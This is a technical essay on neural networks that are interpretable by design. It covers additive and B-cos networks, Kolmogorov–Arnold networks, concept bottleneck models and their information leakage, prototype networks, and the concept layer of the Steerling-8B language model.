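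Designers can add terms for pairs of inputs, fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ), which an engineer reads as a coloured map instead of a curve. One such term would be enough for the valve monitor. But 100 inputs have 4,950 pairs, so designers must choose a few. Pair terms also make the sum harder to identify because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, they can absorb effects that belong to single inputs.

Di Cecco proposes measuring the interactions in an ordinary network first. The method takes two examples, x and x̃, swaps the value of input i between them, and compares the four outputs:

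Qᵢ = f(x) − f(x with x̃'s value of i) − f(x̃ with x's value of i) + f(x̃)

This quantity is zero for every pair of examples and every input only if the network is additive. For a correct valve monitor, the examples [0, 0] and [1, 1] give 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. Di Cecco also adds the average of Qᵢ² to the loss as a penalty. In a small network for California Housing, a light penalty removed 91% of the interaction and raised the mean squared error only from 0.370 to 0.378. Removing nearly all of the interaction raised the error to 0.470.

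The average can hide an interaction that matters only in rare cases, and a safety requirement may concern those cases. A penalty also gives a weaker guarantee than separate networks. As Di Cecco acknowledges, the network may keep interactions in regions without data.

### Weights that change with the input

Other designs keep the sum but let each term depend on the whole input. David Alvarez Melis and Tommi Jaakkola introduced self-explaining neural networks in 2018. One network computes a few concepts, h₁ to h_k, another computes a relevance score for each, and the output is usually their weighted sum:

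f(x) = θ₁(x)·h₁(x) + … + θ_k(x)·h_k(x)

An engineer can multiply a concept's value by its relevance to get that concept's contribution to one decision. If the concept "heavy debts" has a value of 2 and a relevance of 0.4, it contributes 0.8. For the next applicant, the same debts may have a relevance of 0.1, so the engineer can't apply the first applicant's result to the second.

The architecture guarantees only that the products add up to the output, which is a very weak guarantee because any network fits the formula. A designer could set h₁ to 1 and let θ₁ be an entire opaque network. To prevent this, training adds penalties that favour concepts people can interpret and relevance scores that stay stable when the input changes slightly. Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *B-cos LM*, note that such penalties don't guarantee better explanations. Engineers therefore have to test whether the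 scores are stable and what the concepts mean.

B-cos networks build the restriction into each unit. Unlike an ordinary unit, a B-cos unit has no bias. It scales its weights to a vector ŵ of length 1, and shrinks the result when ŵ and the input x point in different directions:

output = |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1) × (ŵ · x)

The cosine is 1 when the two directions match and 0 when they are at right angles. The designer chooses B, often between 1.5 and 2. Suppose B = 2 and ŵ = (0.8, 0.6). The input (4, 3) points the same way as ŵ, so the unit outputs 3.2 + 1.8 = 5. The input (5, 0) is just as long, but its weighted sum is 4 and its cosine is 0.8, so the unit outputs 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. For the unit to produce a large output, training has to turn its weights towards patterns that occur in the data.

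For any given input, the cosine is a fixed number, so the unit acts as a list of fixed weights. Multiplying these weights through all the layers gives a single matrix W(x), and the output is exactly W(x)·x. *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) explains that this summary is complete because no bias is left over. An engineer runs the network forward once and backward once, then multiplies each input value by its weight in W(x) to get that value's contribution. Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, point out that networks with ReLU units can be rewritten in a similar way, but their weights needn't resemble anything in the input.

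The contributions in these explanations add up exactly to the unit's output for a given input, but they only approximately predict its output for a different one. For the input (4, 3), the contributions are 3.2 and 1.8, so deleting the second input should leave 3.2. The unit outputs 2.56 instead, because the deletion also lowers the cosine. Groß and colleagues consider these explanations faithful by construction, which is too strong if a faithful explanation has to predict what happens when someone changes an input.

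Wang and colleagues tested such predictions on language models. They converted BERT, a model that can sort text into categories, into a B-cos network with B = 1.5. They then masked the words that an explanation ranked highest and measured how many percentage points the probability of the predicted category fell. A larger fall means a better explanation.

| Explanation | News topics (AG News) | Film reviews (IMDB) | Hate speech (HateXplain) |
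|---|---|---|---|
| Best post hoc method, ordinary BERT | 52.2 | 58.3 | 44.9 |
| Best post hoc method, B-cos BERT | 58.0 | 70.1 | 44.9 |
| B-cos contributions, B-cos BERT | 64.2 | 75.3 | 59.7 |

The B-cos contributions did best on all three datasets. On film reviews, more than two-thirds of the gain over ordinary BERT also appeared when a post hoc method explained the B-cos network, so much of the improvement there seems to come from the network being easier to explain with any method. The conversion lowered accuracy by about one point on news and hate speech and by 4.2 points on film reviews. Five annotators rated the B-cos explanations easier to understand than those from three post hoc methods. Wang and colleagues tested only classifiers, so these results may not apply to models that write text.

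Groß and colleagues applied the design to networks that read graphs, such as molecules drawn as atoms and bonds. The loss of accuracy was larger on two chemical datasets, where the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell from 0.80 to 0.72 and from 0.79 to 0.73. On handwritten digits, the score rose from 0.86 to 0.93. In a third chemical dataset, eight known atoms determine the right answer. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the overlap between those atoms and the ones the explanation ranked highest was 0.96, compared with 0.83 for the best rival method. Groß and colleagues note that this overlap measures plausibility, not faithfulness.

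### Curves inside the network

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks replace the weights on the connections with curves that training can shape. They take their name from a theorem that any continuous function of n inputs on a bounded range is a combination of sums and one-dimensional curves:

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ_q Φ_q( Σ_p φ_q,p(x_p) ), with q from 1 to 2n + 1 and p from 1 to n

Each inner curve φ acts on a single input. The outer curves Φ act on sums of the results, which is how the inputs interact. In practice, designers choose the number of curves and layers, and each layer feeds its sums into the next. *An Interpretable AI Framework to Disentangle Self-Interacting and Cold Dark Matter* (2025) describes this design for a network that classifies galaxy clusters.

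A network of this kind can monitor the valve with three curves. Two are straight lines that pass the sensor readings on unchanged, and the third, an outer curve, turns their sum into a flag, which is 0 for a sum of 0, 1 for a sum of 1, and 0 for a sum of 2. The old logs contain no examples with a sum of 2, so training on them would leave the curve's height there undetermined. An engineer who plotted the curve over the training data would see this gap, which is much harder to notice in a table of weights.

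The architecture guarantees that every connection is a curve someone can plot, but it doesn't split the output into one contribution per input, because the outer curves mix the inputs. In a network with several layers, most curves also act on internal values that nobody has labelled.

In *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models*, Alves and Vicente (2026) put such layers into a language model with about 10 million parameters and recovered all 884,736 curves. Looking at each curve for one second would take a reviewer ten days without a break, so they checked by computer whether a simple formula, such as a cubic, could describe the most active curves. The result depended on the grid size, which sets how many bends a curve can have.

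| Grid size | Most active curves that match a simple formula | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% | 0.288 |
| 5 | 18.7% | 0.312 |
| 10 | 13.3% | 0.371 |

At grid size 2, about 63% of the curves matched a formula before any training, so the restriction on their shape accounted for much of their simplicity. That need not count against the design, because the more flexible curves were harder to read and predicted no better.

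The stronger objection is that the readable version did worse than an ordinary network. It took about twice as long to generate text (613 milliseconds against 309). On a quick version of a test of picking the grammatical sentence from a pair, it scored about 59% and the ordinary network about 63%, while guessing would score 50%. Other variants of the design roughly matched the ordinary network on the full test, but Alves and Vicente found no consistent advantage for any of them.

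*Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Hou, Ji and colleagues, 2024) made similar criticisms earlier. According to Gao and colleagues, it showed that these networks often train unstably, need much more computation, and fall behind ordinary networks as the model or the number of inputs grows. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes them as unproven at the scale of large language models. Their best results are in science, where the inputs are few and already have names.

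### Pixels and words

Agarwal and colleagues mention in a footnote that additive models are interpretable only if their inputs are. A requirement can refer to credit history but not to "the pixel in row 120, column 45". An additive model of pixels would also work badly, since a pixel would contribute the same amount whether it belonged to a face or a wall.

B-cos networks can handle pictures because their weights change with the input. Their contributions form a map of the picture that can expose some faults. If a pedestrian detector relies on zebra crossings, the largest contributions should lie on the stripes. If they lie on the person, the reviewer still doesn't know whether the network responded to a human shape or to a bright coat. Each map also covers only one picture, so it can't show that the network meets a requirement for all pictures.

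A requirement about hate speech concerns what a sentence does, so tracing a decision to individual words is not enough, although words look more promising because they have meanings. Wang and colleagues looked at test sentences containing the word "black", 49% of which people had labelled as hateful or offensive. Ordinary BERT gave that label to 53% of them, the B-cos version with B = 1.5 to 57%, and the version with B = 2.5 to 74%. The contributions can show that "black" pushed a sentence towards the label, but not whether the network took the word as part of an attack on a group or as a description of a car. With B = 2.5, the network also gave more weight to the markers that BERT adds to the start and end of every text, which have no meaning.

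To meet a requirement like "flag attacks on a group, but not mentions of it", designers need a term for "attack on a group". Some language models compute their output as a sum over named concepts like this one.

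## Giving internal units a meaning: concept and prototype layers

Designers can give a network a unit for "attack on a group" by using a concept bottleneck, a layer with one unit for each concept that people have labelled in the training examples.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave a simple recipe for this. They resize one layer of an ordinary network so that it has one unit per concept. Everything before that layer, g, turns the input x into concept scores. Everything after it, the label head f, turns the scores into the output:

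concept scores = g(x)

output = f(concept scores)

The label head receives only the concept scores, not the input. If the network grades the arthritis in a knee X-ray as severe, it does so entirely because of its scores for "bone spurs", "narrow joint space" and the other concepts. This is true whatever the weights are, but whether the "bone spurs" score measures bone spurs depends on training.

### Two losses and three ways to train

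The concept loss measures how far the scores are from people's marks, and the task loss is the usual loss on the final output. In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts from the input, while f separately learns to predict the answer from the true concepts. Engineers connect the two afterwards. Sequential training also starts with g, but f then learns from the scores that g actually produces, mistakes included. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to reduce

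total loss = task loss + λ × concept loss

The designer chooses λ. At zero, the result is an ordinary network whose units have names for no reason.

Koh and colleagues tried all three on 36,369 knee X-rays and 11,788 photographs of birds. The knee network had to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 using ten concepts that radiologists use to assign the grade. The bird network had to pick one of 200 species using 112 concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape.

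| Training | Knee grade, typical error (RMSE) | Wrong species | Knee concepts, typical error (RMSE) | Wrong bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 (probe) | 9.3% (probe) |

These networks are old now, but the comparison made the design popular. The concept layer did not reduce accuracy on the knee task, though it did somewhat on the bird task. On knees, the sequential network also needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary one. Koh and colleagues then trained probes on the ordinary network, and these recovered the concepts much less accurately than the concept layers did.

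In another experiment, they pasted each species onto its own type of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network then misidentified 63% of the birds, while the concept networks misidentified 48% to 50%. Many species share a concept such as "black wings", so the concept appears against many backgrounds and the background is a poor clue to it. A pedestrian detector that relies on zebra crossings might benefit from a concept layer in the same way, provided its concepts also occur away from crossings.

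### Correcting a concept by hand

A radiologist may notice that a high score for "bone spurs" comes from a flaw in the image. With a concept layer, the radiologist can overwrite the score, and the label head recalculates the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with their true values. Replacing two concepts cut the error in grading knees from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten replaced, the independent network did best, as one would expect, because its label head had been trained on true values.

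Such a correction tests an explanation of the grade. If the grade is severe because the joint space is narrow, lowering the score for narrowing should lower the grade. But the correction only changes a number in the network, so it doesn't show what would happen if a doctor removed the bone spur.

One joint network, which Koh and colleagues trained on the knee task with λ set to 0.01, failed the test because supplying the true concepts made its predicted grades slightly less accurate.

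### A correct label with something else behind it

Suppose a network has to distinguish male cardinals from male summer tanagers, and its only concept is "red". Both birds are red. Joint training could still produce these scores:

| Bird | Is it red? | Score for "red" | Rounded score | Answer, with a cut-off at 0.55 | Answer after someone corrects "red" to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer tanager | Yes | 0.51 | Yes | Summer tanager | Cardinal |
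| Cardinal | Yes | 0.59 | Yes | Cardinal | Cardinal |

The model gets both the concept and the species right every time. But redness can't separate two red birds, so the score must carry information about something else, perhaps the cardinal's crest. **Leakage** is information that a concept unit carries beyond the meaning of its label. It gives a false explanation to a reviewer who reads "cardinal, because red", and a reviewer who corrects a tanager's score from 0.51 to 1 changes the prediction to cardinal.

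Joint training rewards this. The usual concept loss is −ln(score) when the concept is present, which gives 0.67 for the tanager and 0.53 for the cardinal, averaging 0.60. With λ at 0.01, the value Koh and colleagues used for birds, that adds 0.006 to the total loss. A label head that can't tell the species apart has a task loss of at least ln 2, or 0.69. A sufficiently steep cut-off at a score of 0.55 removes nearly all of that task loss.

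Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, looked for leakage in the knee networks by training them with one concept at a time. If a unit holds only its concept, the network shouldn't predict the grade much better than you could from the concept's true value. For the tenth concept, predicting from the true value gave an error of 0.80, whereas the joint network's error was 0.44, almost as low as the 0.42 for a joint network with all ten concepts. The other nine concepts gave similar results, with joint errors between 0.45 and 0.50. The independent networks' errors were mostly close to those from the true concepts.

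Margeloiu and colleagues also used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that affect a unit. The maps for "leg colour" did not highlight the leg, even in an independent network. They concede that the maps may be at fault, but the bird data could also explain the result. Koh and colleagues had given every bird of a species the same concept marks, by majority vote, so a unit that recognises the species can predict the right leg colour without using the leg.

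Keeping the task out of the concept training doesn't prevent leakage either. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. Its two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", and they removed every 4 and 5 from the data. The true concepts were therefore always "no", so the network's accuracy should have been 50%, but with sequential training it reached 69%. The label head used differences in the concept scores among the remaining digits. A score for "is a 4" reflects how much a picture looks like a 4, so a 1 and a 6 can get different scores even though the answer for both is no.

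They then tried concepts with no meaning, which they made by cutting the space of possible pictures along random planes. Here the digits were 0, 1, 6 and 7, and the task was again to tell odd from even.

| Random concepts | Accuracy with rounded concepts | Accuracy with unrounded scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

High accuracy through a concept layer is therefore poor evidence that the concepts matter to the task, especially when there are many of them.

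### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compare what a score reveals with what the true concept reveals. They use mutual information, I(a, b), which measures how much knowing a reduces uncertainty about b, and entropy, H(y), which is the uncertainty about y to begin with. The concepts-task leakage of concept i is

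CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(scoreᵢ, y) − I(conceptᵢ, y)] / H(y))

In the red bird example, the score contains all the information needed to identify the species while the true concept contains none, so CTL is 1, the maximum. A companion measure, interconcept leakage (ICL), applies the same idea to pairs of concepts. It would be high if the score for "red" contained more information about whether a bird has a crest than the bird's actual redness does.

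Leakage can be completely invisible in ordinary accuracy figures. Parisini and colleagues trained two networks on pictures of simple shapes, and both got every concept and every answer right. When they replaced all the scores with the true concepts, one network kept its accuracy, but the other's fell to 67 percentage points below that of a label head trained on true concepts. CTL and ICL correctly identified the leaky network. Across eight experiments, the correlation between CTL and the accuracy lost under correction ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, so CTL is informative but can't replace the correction test.

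The correction test can also miss leakage. If correcting a network's concepts makes it perform worse, the network leaks, but a network that improves may leak too. Estimating the information is difficult as well. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) propose another measure in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*. They tested it mainly on synthetic data and found that its stability depended on the classifier used to compute it.

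A low leakage score can mean that a model bypasses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, with one training run each, and found a CTL of 0.052 for the standard concept bottleneck and 0.002 for ECBM. ECBM's score was lower because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. An engineer has to check that the concepts affect the output before relying on a low score.

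### What the remedies cost

Parisini and colleagues trace leakage to four main causes: a small λ, scores that can hold more detail than the marks, missing concepts, and a label head too simple for the task. Raising λ reduces leakage, but in their experiments leakage never fell to zero, and above a λ of about 10 the networks often failed to learn the task properly.

**Hard concepts** remove the surplus detail by rounding each score to 0 or 1 before the label head receives it. Both red birds then get a 1, and the network has to guess. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), rounding cut accuracy to about 50% on two datasets with deliberately irrelevant concepts, where unrounded scores had done much better. Designers can tell from this drop that their concepts are inadequate. Rounding also makes the remaining leakage easier to find, since a rounded unit can carry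 extra information only by getting its concept wrong, and engineers can count those errors. Rounding doesn't make the concepts relevant, as the 78% from 100 meaningless ones shows.

**Side channels**, the unlabelled part of hybrid designs, are meant to hold what the named concepts leave out. Mahinpei and colleagues tested one on a task with three independent concepts, where the answer was yes if at least two were true. Someone who knows only two of the concepts is right 75% of the time, because they have to guess when the two differ. A joint network with just those two concepts exceeded 90% because information about the third leaked into its concept units. When they added an unlabelled unit, it didn't reliably take on the missing concept, and the labelled units kept leaking.

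Koh and colleagues had already warned that a side channel undermines correction because it may carry the same concept a person is trying to change. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, call the resulting model a partial black box.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that designers should accept some leakage because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. With only 22 concepts for the 200 bird species, an independent network got 47.6% right, while a network that also had 500 unlabelled units got 73.3%. To keep the concepts in use, Espinosa Zarlenga added a loss that penalised wrong answers when all the concepts were set to their true values. The network then improved when people corrected it, and its concept scores were about as accurate as the independent network's. On average, 4.3 of the five largest weights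 for each species in its label head were also among the independent network's five largest, compared with 2.0 without the extra loss.

This is good evidence that a side channel needn't ruin accuracy or correction, but much weaker evidence that the network remains traceable. The two networks have the same named concepts, so most of the extra 26 points must come from the unlabelled units. Anyone tracing such a network should report the trace's **coverage**, the share of each output that the named parts account for, and describe the rest as unexplained. Espinosa Zarlenga sets aside the worry that leaked information lets a network exploit accidental patterns, on the grounds that all neural networks have this problem. But a lender may have left "age" off the concept list to keep it out of the decision, and 500 unnamed numbers could easily encode it.

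**Concept embeddings** give each concept two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mix them according to the score:

vector passed on = score × present vector + (1 − score) × absent vector

The concept loss applies only to the score. The network computes both vectors anew for each input, and they can carry other information about that input. Parisini and colleagues point to a bird experiment in which removing up to 90% of the concepts left accuracy essentially unchanged. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also warns that these networks may be less interpretable than the standard design.

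Embeddings often respond well to correction because their training includes random corrections, but the response can be misleading. A correction selects the vector that matches the true concept. Training can make that vector more informative about the answer than the other one, so the correction itself reveals information about the answer. Parisini and colleagues found this on two of the five datasets they checked.

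**Limits on the number of concepts** a decision can draw on help prevent the label head from reconstructing the network's original internal vector, which it can do with enough concepts, whatever their names are. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, therefore count the concepts needed to cover 95% of the total contribution to a class, ignoring signs, and average the count over pictures and classes. If the contributions are 5, 3, 1, 0.6 and 0.4, the first three concepts cover 90% of the total and the first four cover 96%, so the count is four.

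De Santis and colleagues tested this limit by replacing the concept names with random words. One existing method looked for each concept only in pictures of the classes it had assigned that concept to. With one or two random words per decision, it came close to the accuracy of an unrestricted network, because learning a "concept" marked in only one class amounts to learning the class. Once the marking was corrected, real concepts did better than random words at about three to five per decision. In De Santis and colleagues' own method, that advantage had largely disappeared by ten per decision.

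A short explanation can still name the wrong concepts. Panousis and Marcos found that networks often maintain their accuracy by using concepts that aren't in the image. The usual measure of concept accuracy can miss this problem because most concepts are absent from any given image. If 10 of 100 concepts are present, a network that marks all of them absent is 90% accurate. They recommend precision instead, the share of active concepts that are actually present, and combine it with accuracy and sparsity in a single score. This score tracked people's trust in a network better than standard measures did, so it is a good guide to plausibility but not to faithfulness.

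Parisini and colleagues suggest starting with a check that takes little effort. Designers can train several label heads, from simple to complex, on the true concepts alone. If none is accurate enough, the concept list is incomplete, and designers should either extend it or give up on a concept layer for that task. This is the most useful advice for someone tracing a requirement, because it tests the list before a network can learn to bypass it.

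### Taking the concepts from a trained network

A prescribed list can also contain concepts that the data don't show. De Santis and colleagues found "warm to the touch" among the concepts a language model had generated for pictures of skin lesions. Their method, the mechanistic concept bottleneck, starts with a network that already does the task well and builds the list from what that network has learned.

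The candidate concepts are the units of a sparse autoencoder, most of which are inactive on any one input. The language model GPT-4.1 compares ten pictures that strongly activate a unit with ten that don't, and proposes a name for the concept. It then marks whether the concept is present in each of about 1,000 pictures. A new concept layer learns from these marks, and a label head with few connections learns to predict the class. De Santis and colleagues don't use the autoencoder's units directly because each name is only a guess about what a unit responds to.

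With an average of five concepts per decision, the results were:

| | Birds | Skin lesions | Everyday objects (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| Mechanistic concept bottleneck | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| Best earlier concept bottleneck | 69.1% | 64.6% | 62.2% |
| Concepts in the list | 278 | 73 | 2,648 |

Naming and marking cost about 16 cents per concept, or roughly $420 for ImageNet. The explanations can show the source of a mistake. In one wrong diagnosis, the network had detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" and predicted basal cell carcinoma. Setting that concept to zero produced the correct diagnosis.

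The gain in accuracy weakens the link with design intent. In Koh and colleagues' design, the list contains the concepts that designers want a decision to depend on, whereas here it contains those a network came to depend on when training rewarded only correct answers. If the original network had learned to recognise pedestrians by zebra crossings, "striped road surface" would probably appear in the list, with a correct label and a large weight. The skin-lesion network did list terms about skin tone for ordinary moles, though De Santis and colleagues think GPT-4.1 misread the highlighted area in those pictures.

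Designers can repair part of the link by reviewing the list before they train the label head. They can compare each concept with the written requirement, delete the ones they don't want, and record why they kept the others, which makes the list a traceable design decision. But a review can't add a concept that the original network never learned, and information about a deleted concept may leak through those that remain. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a systematic way to check whether a concept layer has learned its concepts as intended, because the path from the picture to the concepts is still opaque.

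Designers who care about only a few concepts can choose in advance where a network represents them. In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) trained a network to reproduce colours and reserved one direction in its internal vector for "red". During training, an extra loss pulled examples labelled "red" towards that direction, and only about 83 of 96,064 examples needed the label. Removing the "red" component from the vector spoiled the network's reproduction of reds but left lime and purple intact.

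When they instead deleted the weights for that dimension, the network lost cyan as well as red. Training had put cyan in the space reserved for red, which no one could have known from the label. A second version pushed all other colours out of that dimension, and deleting its weights then affected only red. The second version had at most ten units in any hidden layer, and both versions handled only colours, so these results are limited evidence about whether larger networks would keep other concepts out of a reserved space.

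### Prototypes: explaining by example

Some visual features are easier to show than to name. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, which classifies a picture by comparing its parts with parts of training pictures, called prototypes. Training requires only a class label for each picture, with no labels for parts such as beaks or wings, and the paper reports accuracy comparable to that of a similar network without prototypes.

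The network first turns the picture into a grid of vectors, one for each region. It compares each vector z with each prototype p, which is a vector of the same length. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, give the similarity as

similarity = ln[(distance + 1) / (distance + ε)]

where the distance is between z and p, and ε is a small constant. If ε is 0.0001, a distance of 1 gives a similarity of 0.7, a distance of 0.01 gives 4.6, and a perfect match gives 9.2. The network keeps the highest similarity for each prototype. As *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) describes, the last layer then weights these scores and adds them up for each class.

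*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of such networks, describes training in three steps. The first adjusts the image-processing layers and the prototypes together while the last layer stays fixed. The second replaces each prototype with the vector of the nearest patch in the training pictures, and the third adjusts the last layer. Because of the second step, an engineer can display every prototype as a patch of a training picture, and can therefore trace a decision to particular training data, which a concept score does not allow. The trace is incomplete because all the other training pictures helped to determine which patches count as near.

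A patch also doesn't show which of its features the network matches. A prototype showing a red wing could stand for the colour, the outline or the texture of the feathers. Hoffmann and colleagues tested whether the network's similarity scores agree with human judgements of similarity. They took photographs that ProtoPNet classified correctly, in which a prototype of a bird's head matched the head in the picture. They then added noise, too faint for people to notice, designed to move the match. The network still classified the species correctly, but the head prototype now matched the bird's stomach, with an even higher similarity score.

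Their other experiment tested a problem that, unlike that noise, could easily arise in practice. They saved the training pictures of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, as if those pictures had come from a different source. When they tested the network on compressed pictures of those species, it matched sensible parts of the birds. On uncompressed versions of the same pictures, which look nearly identical to people, the similarity scores dropped sharply and accuracy also fell. The network had relied partly on traces of the compression, but its explanations didn't reveal this because they only showed a patch of one bird beside a patch of another.

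Hoffmann and colleagues found that training on altered pictures made the matches more robust but reduced accuracy. Labelling a prototype raises the same problem as labelling a concept unit. An engineer who wants to tell a reviewer that a prototype means "red wing" has to write down that meaning first, then test it on pictures in which the colour, shape and file quality change separately.

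## Concept layers in language models

The largest concept layer described so far had 2,648 concepts and was used only to name the object in a picture. A language model has to choose among about 100,000 tokens and handle any subject, so it needs many more concepts. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Their company, Guide Labs, trained the model from scratch with 33,732 named concepts and about 8 billion parameters. Barbiero calls it the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design. Most of the published results on it come from Guide Labs.

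Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It is trained to fill in parts of a text hidden by a mask token. It generates text in blocks of 64 tokens, filling the positions within each block in any order.

### Where the concepts come from

Guide Labs needed concept labels for more than a trillion tokens and found no existing list broad enough. Its *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the June version of the same technical report, explains how the company made one. Engineers split 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, each about 150 tokens long for ordinary text. A language model tagged every chunk with short phrases, producing 14 million different tags. The engineers sorted these into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones. A language model then named the rest and merged near-duplicates. Nearly all of the resulting concepts are topics, but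 about 80 describe tone, 38 concern demographic groups and 8 concern alignment. A smaller model then labelled all 11 billion chunks of the training data.

The list therefore reflects what people write about, and 38% of it is science. It isn't based on anyone's requirements, so a company that wants to trace the requirement "flag attacks on a group" has to look for a concept close to it.

Guide Labs checked the concept names with people. Nine annotators saw only the words most strongly associated with each concept. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of their answers, and that they did not in 17%. Eight annotators then rated how well various names fitted the word lists for 34 concepts, without knowing where the names came from. Machine-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other people 3.50, and names of similar but different concepts 2.72. These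 results are good evidence that the names describe the labelled text, but they can't show that a unit in Steerling-8B responds to what its name describes, because the annotators never saw the units.

### Rebuilding the final vector

At each position, the transformer produces a final vector, h. An ordinary model sends h straight to the unembedding. In Steerling-8B, a concept module first computes a score between 0 and 1 for every named concept, and for about 101,000 unnamed ones whose use training decides. Madsen and colleagues call these "known" and "unknown" concepts. Each concept also has a learned vector, its embedding. The module works as follows:

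known part = sum of score × embedding over the known concepts

unknown part = sum of score × embedding over the unknown concepts

residual = h − known part − unknown part

rebuilt vector = known part + unknown part + residual

The unembedding multiplies the rebuilt vector by a list of weights, w, for each token. Multiplying a sum gives the same result as multiplying its parts and adding them up, so each logit splits exactly:

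logit = known part · w + unknown part · w + residual · w

The first two terms split further, into one contribution per concept. Suppose "Risk and Danger" has a score of 0.7, and the dot product of its embedding and the weights for the token "risk" is 3. The concept then adds 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 to that token's logit. This split would not work with a non-linear output layer. For example, ReLU(2 − 3) is 0, but ReLU(2) + ReLU(−3) is 2. Softmax is also non-linear, so the split applies to logits, not probabilities.

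This exactness follows from the definition of the residual. If you substitute that definition into the last step, the known and unknown parts cancel and the rebuilt vector is h. On an ordinary run, the unembedding receives exactly what the transformer produced, and the split would be just as exact if the concept scores were random numbers. The scores affect the output only when someone edits them while holding the residual fixed, or removes the residual. Exactness therefore doesn't guarantee that the terms are meaningful, and training has to make them so, as with self-explaining networks.

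In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) used an earlier, stricter design that left out the residual, so every prediction had to pass through the concepts. Madsen and colleagues kept the residual in Steerling-8B because leaving it out reduced capability too much in trials on models with about 1 billion parameters.

The same vector can also be split in other ways. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which reports an independent test of the model, gives the length of h as 4,096 numbers. At most 4,096 embeddings can point in independent directions, so the 33,732 known concepts must overlap, and different combinations of them can add up to the same known part. The vector alone therefore can't determine how much of that part to attribute to "Investing and Capital Markets" and how much to "Retail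 Speculative Trading", which only the training labels can settle. The unknown concepts overlap even more because Guide Labs, to save memory, builds all 101,000 of their embeddings from 256 shared vectors, which leaves at most 256 independent directions.

### What the four losses are for

The **language loss** penalises wrong guesses at the hidden tokens. Training computes it from the rebuilt vector, so it also adjusts the concept module.

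The **concept loss** teaches the known concepts their meanings. The labels show that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk, but not at which token, so training combines a concept's scores at the hidden tokens:

chunk score = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − sₙ)

If the scores at three tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the chunk score is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64, which the loss compares with the chunk's label. A high score at any one token is enough to match a positive label, so this loss doesn't favour a high "dessert" score at "ice cream" over one at "shop".

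The **reconstruction loss** pushes the unknown part towards what remains of h after subtracting the embeddings of the correct known concepts. If the known scores are right and the unknown part matches its target, the residual is zero. Without a loss like this, the residual could account for almost the whole prediction, even though the split would still be exact.

The **independence loss** penalises correlation between the known and unknown parts, so that the unknown concepts don't duplicate the known ones. It detects only linear relationships.

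Training also drops parts of the residual at random, which discourages the model from relying on it. To limit leakage, training replaces the predicted known concepts with the correct ones, every time at first and about half the time later.

### Five conditions and their limit

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if its training procedure gives it five properties.

| Condition | Requirement | Steerling-8B |
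|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The variables in the explanation take part in computing the output | Holds for edits that keep the residual fixed; on an unedited run, the residual cancels the scores |
| Agreement | The explanation predicts the effect of a change within a stated tolerance | Exact for edits to the final concept scores, but not for changes to earlier layers |
| Validity | Training prepared the model for the kind of change that the test makes | Holds for hiding a token; for concepts, only within the normal range of scores |
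| Interpretation | Each description says accurately what its variable encodes | Needs a test for each concept |
| Coverage | The variables account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest | 87.6% on average, counting the unknown concepts |

The first three conditions concern cause and effect, and the last two concern meaning. A concept with leakage can meet the first three and still fail the fourth.

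Madsen and colleagues explicitly limit the definition to specified questions, such as which concepts contributed to a token, and do not claim that people can understand every neuron or attention head. In Steerling-8B, this excludes most of the computation, because the split begins only after the transformer has produced h. An engineer can trace exactly how "Risk and Danger" contributed to the token "risk", but can't trace how the transformer arrived at the 0.7 in the same way.

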